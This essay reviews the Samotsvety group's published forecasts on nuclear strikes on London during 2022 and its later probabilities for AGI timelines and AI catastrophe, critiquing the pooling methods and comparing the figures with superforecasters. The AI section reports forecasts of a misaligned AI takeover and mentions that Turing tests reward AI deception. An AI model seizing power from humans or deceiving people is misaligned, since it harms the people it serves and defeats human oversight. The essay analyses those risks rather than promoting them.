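But the law assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Yagudin explained how to change this assumption in the comments on the March forecast. The law starts from a Beta(1, 1) distribution and adds one to the second number for each peaceful year. Starting from Beta(1, b) instead gives a yearly probability of 1 / (1 + b + n) after n peaceful years. After 69 such years, someone who would have given odds of 20 to 1 against nuclear war before seeing any history gets 1.1% a year, and someone who would have given 200 to 1 gets 0.4%. So this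 method always gives a probability, but 69 years of peace are too few to settle it, and much of the answer comes from the starting assumption.

Scoblic's numbers also changed considerably. In June, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) multiplied a 5% chance of conventional war, a 95% chance that Russia would then use nuclear weapons and a 50% chance of escalation to NATO's cities to get 2.4%. They called the 95% nearly the worst case. In March, Scoblic had given 25% for the same step.

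### Does counting hours trivialise the danger?

Scoblic also argued that counting lost hours equates an apocalypse with a daily nap, and that officials who hear of a 0.067% risk may decide to ignore it. A commenter replied that the forecast was for individuals and had helped in advising friends on when to leave town.

The units work well for that purpose because they put the danger on the same scale as the downsides of moving out. But they count only the reader's own death. Using Scoblic's population figure of 1.6 million, the same forecast would imply about 150 expected deaths a month in central London if nobody left. That excludes deaths elsewhere and any later consequences. A government should care about that number, though it is of little use to someone deciding whether to rent a room in the country.

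### October 2022

By October Ukraine was retaking territory and Vladimir Putin had discussed using nuclear weapons. Samotsvety forecast again, in a post that Yagudin co-signed, with seven forecasters and a chain that now started in Ukraine:

| Step | Each within a month | Each within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine, given use | 2.5% | 9.6% |
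| London hit, given spread | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The time window restarts at each step, so the first column can cover up to three months and the second up to three years. Samotsvety guessed that people staying in London would lose 2 to 300 hours of life, a smaller loss than leaving would be for most readers. It recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On the monthly chain, that would raise the risk to London nearly twentyfold.

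The forecasters thought a nuclear weapon would be of little military value along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, and expected that using one would alienate India and frighten Russia's elite. But one forecaster cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts should never go below 5% when a decision depends on one person.

The escalation estimate is again the weakest. In *Why I think there's a one in six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave an 80% chance that NATO would answer nuclear use with a conventional strike on Russia, and a 70% chance of rapid escalation after that. Multiplying these gives 56%, more than 20 times Samotsvety's 2.5%.

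The group also asked its forecasters directly for the chance that London would be hit in October, and got 0.066%, over three times the result of the chain. Sempere had expected the direct answer to be lower because it allowed less time. The direct question also covered other routes to London, but the forecasters put those at only 0.006%. A commenter under Samotsvety's October post found that four of the seven forecasters had given direct answers at least eight times higher than their own chains implied. One of the group replied that people have little feel for such small probabilities unless they break them into steps. That is a reason to prefer the chain, but the forecasters' chains also varied widely. One person's three answers multiply to 1.6%, which alone is enough to raise the plain average of the seven chains to about 0.27%, fourteen times the published figure.

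The post originally put the risk to London at 0.055%, which looked like a fivefold rise since March. After the group corrected its pooling error, the rise was from 0.012% to 0.019%.

The group disagreed about whether the change showed that its March forecast had been poor. Sempere worried that the forecasts were not behaving like a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. If forecasters can foresee that their probability will rise, they should raise it now. Sempere concluded that the group should probably give less extreme probabilities. Others answered that the March forecast had covered only March, and that the war might have taken one of the worst 10% to 20% of its possible courses.

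The others had the better argument, because the martingale rule applies to forecasts of one fixed event and these forecasts covered different months. Even for a fixed event, a sound forecast can rise to five times its starting value up to 20% of the time, and to 1.6 times up to 62% of the time. The rise in forecasts on a question that stayed the same is more worrying. In March, 13 professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) put the chance of a nuclear weapon exploding in Ukraine before 2023 at 1% or less. By October, Metaculus' public forecast was 7%, with much less of the year left. The two groups were different, but forecasters in general may have underestimated the risk in the spring.

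The October post also misreported Scoblic's forecast as a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, and therefore a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. The 5% was the chance of a conventional war within a year. Scoblic's actual monthly figures were 0.10% for a nuclear exchange and 0.07% for a strike on London, so the post overstated them almost fiftyfold. The mistake didn't affect Samotsvety's own forecast, but it made the group's main critic look like an extreme outlier. Scoblic's actual March figure for London was almost the same as the 0.066% that Samotsvety's forecasters gave in October when asked directly.

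### What one quiet year can tell

Within weeks, Samotsvety considered its numbers somewhat dated and its uncertainty slightly lower. On 17 October, Swift Centre forecasters published a forecast in UnHerd (2022) of a 9% chance of a hostile nuclear explosion in Europe by the end of April. At least some of them had also worked on Samotsvety's forecast. If the risk were constant over time, it would be about 16% over a year, the same as Samotsvety's figure for Ukraine, but only 1.3% for the first month, about a quarter of Samotsvety's 5.3%.

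Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in 2022 and has not since. In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of its Security Council, wrote that Moscow had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for using one, according to the Ukrainian news site Vlasti (2026).

The absence of nuclear use that year is weak evidence about whether 16% was a good forecast. A year without nuclear use had an 84% probability if the true chance was 16%, and a 99% probability if it was 1%. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a 54% probability. The quiet year doesn't help in judging the London forecasts, since Samotsvety and Scoblic both thought it nearly certain.

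The beliefs of American officials at the time provide another, imperfect check. Bob Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* describes an intelligence assessment that rose from about 5% to 10% and then to 50%. Separately, a former senior US official gave Sempere a probability of 20% by the end of 2022. Sempere thought this was too high but later regretted not giving it more weight. These figures suggest that 16% was not alarmist. But officials can also be wrong, and *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) found that every major theory of why states refrain from nuclear use could partly explain Russia's restraint, because verifiable evidence is missing.

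The 50% is also less comparable because it was conditional. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, it was the chance of nuclear use if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. If the chance of that encirclement were one in four, the probability of nuclear use following it would be 12.5%. Russia withdrew from the city in November 2022 before its troops were surrounded, so the 50% was not tested either.

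## Forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

In September 2022, between its two nuclear forecasts, Samotsvety published probabilities for advanced AI and for an AI catastrophe. Lifland had mentioned the group's views in a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and a reader asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately sent three questions. Lifland asked eleven forecasters, including Yagudin, all five questions.

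### Five questions and their conditions

The middle columns give the pooled answers of all eleven forecasters, and of the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety:

| Question | All eleven | The five | Range of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
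| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems take power from humans in pursuit of goals that nobody intended them to have. APS-AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. The FTX Foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would.

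The 25% forecast is conditional on nothing else, such as a nuclear war, causing a catastrophe before APS-AI exists. The 38% forecast is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. It has no deadline for the catastrophe and covers any existential catastrophe from AI, not only a takeover. Lifland didn't ask for the chance of AGI by 2070, but interpolating linearly between the answers for 2042 and 2100 gives about 52%. Multiplying that by 38% gives 20%, and the risk from AGI arriving after 2070 would add a little more, so the answers are reasonably consistent.

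Trimming the highest and lowest forecasts made little difference this time. Lifland's ranges include both, and putting them back raises the pooled forecasts from 25% to 27% and from 38% to 42%. Trimming had changed the London forecast eightfold.

The spread of the estimates is a bigger problem. Most of the forecasters had read Carlsmith's report on AI risk, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks, but their estimates of the chance of takeover still ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The forecasters were short of time, so they gave no reasons for their estimates in the post. Lifland had explained his views in the book review, where he put the chance of takeover at 35%, and he thought further reflection could move his estimate to anywhere from 10% to 90%.

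### Were the forecasters already worried?

Lifland reported the five separately because readers might suspect that effective altruists had pushed the numbers up. The five gave lower risk estimates. If trimming had little effect on their answers, the other six must have averaged roughly 40% on takeover and 60% on catastrophe given AGI.

The five were slightly more confident than the whole group that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, but they gave lower risk estimates because they thought such AI would be less dangerous.

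Forecasters with prior involvement in effective altruism gave higher estimates, but this comparison doesn't show why. People who already feared AI may have been drawn to effective altruism, or they may have learned the arguments there. The 14% figure also isn't the estimate of a group of complete outsiders, because several of the five had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. After trimming, it rests on only three of their answers.

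### AGI as a Turing test

In January 2023, the research group Epoch asked Samotsvety for new timelines to include in a literature review. Yagudin and colleagues defined AGI differently, as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who has better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. The judges try to identify the AI, and the human participants try to show that they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

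Eight forecasters answered. The median row is a new calculation from their answers:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
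| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Median | 31% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2038 | 2225 |

F8 and F9 pull the mean 50% date up to 2041, which is later than six of the eight answers. The mean 90% date is too early because it leaves out F1 and F6, who gave no date because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving. Counting them as later than everyone else moves the median 90% date to 2225.

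The post also gives "confidence intervals", such as 16% to 45% for AGI by 2030. They come from the spread of the eight answers, so they measure how much the forecasters disagreed, not how unsure they were about AGI. The 95% interval for the date by which AGI is 90% likely to arrive begins in 2008, fifteen years before the group met.

David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch's review, instead fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with a long tail) to each person's answers and pooled the curves. He reported in a comment to Yagudin and colleagues that this gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% date of 2043, close to the published figures. But the 90% date moved 60 years earlier, to 2104. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never come. The choice of method affects the group's dates for the next few decades much less than its 90% date.

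### Why the forecasts moved

Yagudin and colleagues described the September figures, 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100 but understates the change for the nearer date. Linear interpolation between each forecaster's January answers gives an average of about 52% by 2042, a rise of 20 percentage points in four months with a very similar set of forecasters.

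They gave three reasons. They had spent more time thinking, including about whether they mostly heard arguments from one side. They also relied less on methods such as Laplace's law, which estimate the chance of AGI from how long it has failed to arrive, and more on picturing progress year by year, allowing for a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. And they had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and watching other people build on them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

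The change of definition may explain part of the rise. One working system is enough to pass a Turing test, but the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI also requires it to transform the world, which could take years longer. The group did not ask anyone to forecast under both definitions at once, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects a change in its views.

### A test that may never settle the matter

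A commenter called aogara objected that a Turing test was an odd thing to forecast, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. An AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs. The commenter suggested forecasting economic growth, human disempowerment itself, or the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year.

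Yagudin agreed and said the group had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter. Sempere added that economic output is also a poor measure, since it misses most of the value of things like Wikipedia. The commenter accepted the reply but still thought the group was treating AGI as one thing, when language, vision and robotics might advance at different speeds.

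Yagudin's instruction sensibly avoided silly edge cases, but it makes the forecast harder to score, because the eight forecasters may have had different things in mind and any of them could dispute an unfavorable result. The test also partly measures deception, which is the wrong skill. *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a similar test, lists great skill at deception alongside human-level reasoning. A company has little reason to train a model to hide how fast it works and how much it knows.

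There seems to be no published result from a test this demanding, and Samotsvety's forecast may never get a clean answer.

### 25% or 2%

Superforecasters in the XPT, which ran over the same months as the September survey, were far less worried. Their median forecast was a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3%.

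These events differ from a takeover, since AI could take power and leave most people alive, and people could use AI to kill hundreds of millions without a takeover. But the different definitions can't easily explain the whole gap. Anyone who accepts both the 25% and the 2.13% must believe that at least nine in ten takeovers would spare more than 90% of humanity.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, put the same question to 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Wording therefore explains at most a small part of the disagreement.

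Samotsvety and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) disagree partly about when AGI will arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters surveyed after the tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, using almost exactly the FTX Foundation's definition. The interpolated figure for Samotsvety is four times as high. The superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests was 2060, about two decades later than Samotsvety's 50% date for AGI.

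But the superforecasters' timelines depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, close to Samotsvety's 73% for AGI by then. Their median forecast for AGI by 2070 was 13%, but about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

A reply under *The case for AGI by 2030* gives the superforecasters' 2022 estimates little weight because they came before ChatGPT. That objection applies equally to Samotsvety's September survey, but less to the 13%, which comes from a survey Hadshar dates to between November 2022 and February 2023. A better reason to doubt the superforecasters' estimates is that AI has since exceeded their expectations on all four of the tournament's AI questions with known answers, which favours Samotsvety's shorter timelines.

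Faster progress doesn't show that Samotsvety was right about the danger, though, which is where it differs most from the superforecasters. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%. On a similar assumption, Samotsvety put the risk of existential catastrophe at 38%. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, but a gap this large mostly reflects different views of what very capable AI would do.

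Lifland trusted Samotsvety's answers more than those of superforecasters, though he admitted to bias. About five of the group's forecasters had some expertise in AI, and most had studied Carlsmith's report. The XPT had many more forecasters and rewarded accuracy, but neither advantage is a strong reason to prefer its forecasts of catastrophe, because accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to how likely forecasters thought catastrophe was.

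### Probabilities without precedents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment. Insurers have records of car accidents. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the damage from physics. For AI catastrophe there is no such theory and no set of similar past events, or reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

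Brier scores are little help in deciding whose judgment to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion questions to distinguish a forecaster who knows every true probability from one who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%.

The 25% is less exposed to this problem than the tiny nuclear probabilities were. If Samotsvety habitually gave 25% to events that really had a 1% chance, the error would soon show, because twenty independent events with a 25% chance each will all fail to happen only 0.3% of the time. But there aren't twenty questions that resemble an AI takeover, so the case against the 25% rests on the lack of a reference class.

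Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because forecasting attracts people who already worry about AI. The gap between Samotsvety's 25% and 14% fits that suspicion. But the lack of precedents undermines low estimates too, including 0.12%. They answer that those who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers first. That is a defensible view about politics, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. One reader pointed out that the same uncertainty should apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

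Their practical advice is harder to dispute. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, but the September post gave no reasons for the group's answers. They are also more open to forecasts of AI milestones, where people can build a relevant track record. The January forecast was closer to a milestone forecast, but its loose definition is the kind of ambiguity they warn about.

### What Yagudin has said about AI

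Under the September post, a reader asked whether any consensus among AI experts would change the group's minds. Lifland would give expert surveys little weight because he thought most experts had not considered the question carefully. Yagudin took them more seriously. In a recent survey of researchers who work on language, only 17% had agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in their field. The result surprised Yagudin, who moved somewhat towards longer timelines and lower risk. Yagudin added that new findings about how AI improves with scale could shift the forecast by 10%.

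In a recorded conversation with the researcher Ozzie Gooen in early 2023, Yagudin talked mainly about using language models. Yagudin used them for about ten minutes a day, and had asked ChatGPT for examples of huge projects that stayed secret for a long time, to work out a base rate. ChatGPT gave more than 30, most of them new to Yagudin. Yagudin also expected AI companies to use the models to raise their own productivity, at first mostly through coding tools.

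That expectation has held up well, at least for coding. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were rocking the profession. Yagudin gave no probability of catastrophe in either discussion, and the group's 25% should not be taken as his estimate.

### The forecasts since 2023

In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million direct deaths in a single year within the next ten years. Sempere, who wrote the post, thanks Yagudin for comments but lists seven other people as having supplied the probabilities. The forecast is the newest in the list of posts on Samotsvety's website.

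Six people answered the AI question, giving probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of all six odds corresponds to a probability of 9.7%. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts first, as the group usually does, would have given 11%. A plain average of the six probabilities is 17%.

This time the post includes some of the forecasters' reasoning. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it came, and 20% if it did not:

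0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The 10% forecast matches the highest answer and counts wars fought with AI as well as takeovers. It covers a different event from the 25% forecast, over a much shorter period, so it is not a downward revision of that number. Another forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about taking the geometric mean, which is 2%. A reply under *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, the forum version of the post, described the exercise as "pretty casual".

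The group's mean date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026, which is almost over. If AGI as defined in the January forecast has not arrived, that doesn't count much against the forecast, since the forecasters thought it 90% likely that it wouldn't have. Someone who had given 10% by the end of 2026 and 31% by 2030, and who learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, should now give (31 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 23%, for 2030.

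Wiblin says that experts' timelines got longer during 2025, and that the mood then changed again as evidence of acceleration accumulated. He found that evidence less decisive than it first looked.

Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI development. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published in August, he said that its authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, while leaving open whether that meant the median date or the mode, the single most likely date. The two can be years apart. In the January table, F1's 10% date is 2028 and its 50% date is 2034, but F1 put 29 percentage points of probability between 2028 and 2030 and only 11 on the next four years. A scenario set in F1's most likely years would look much more alarming than one set at F1's median.
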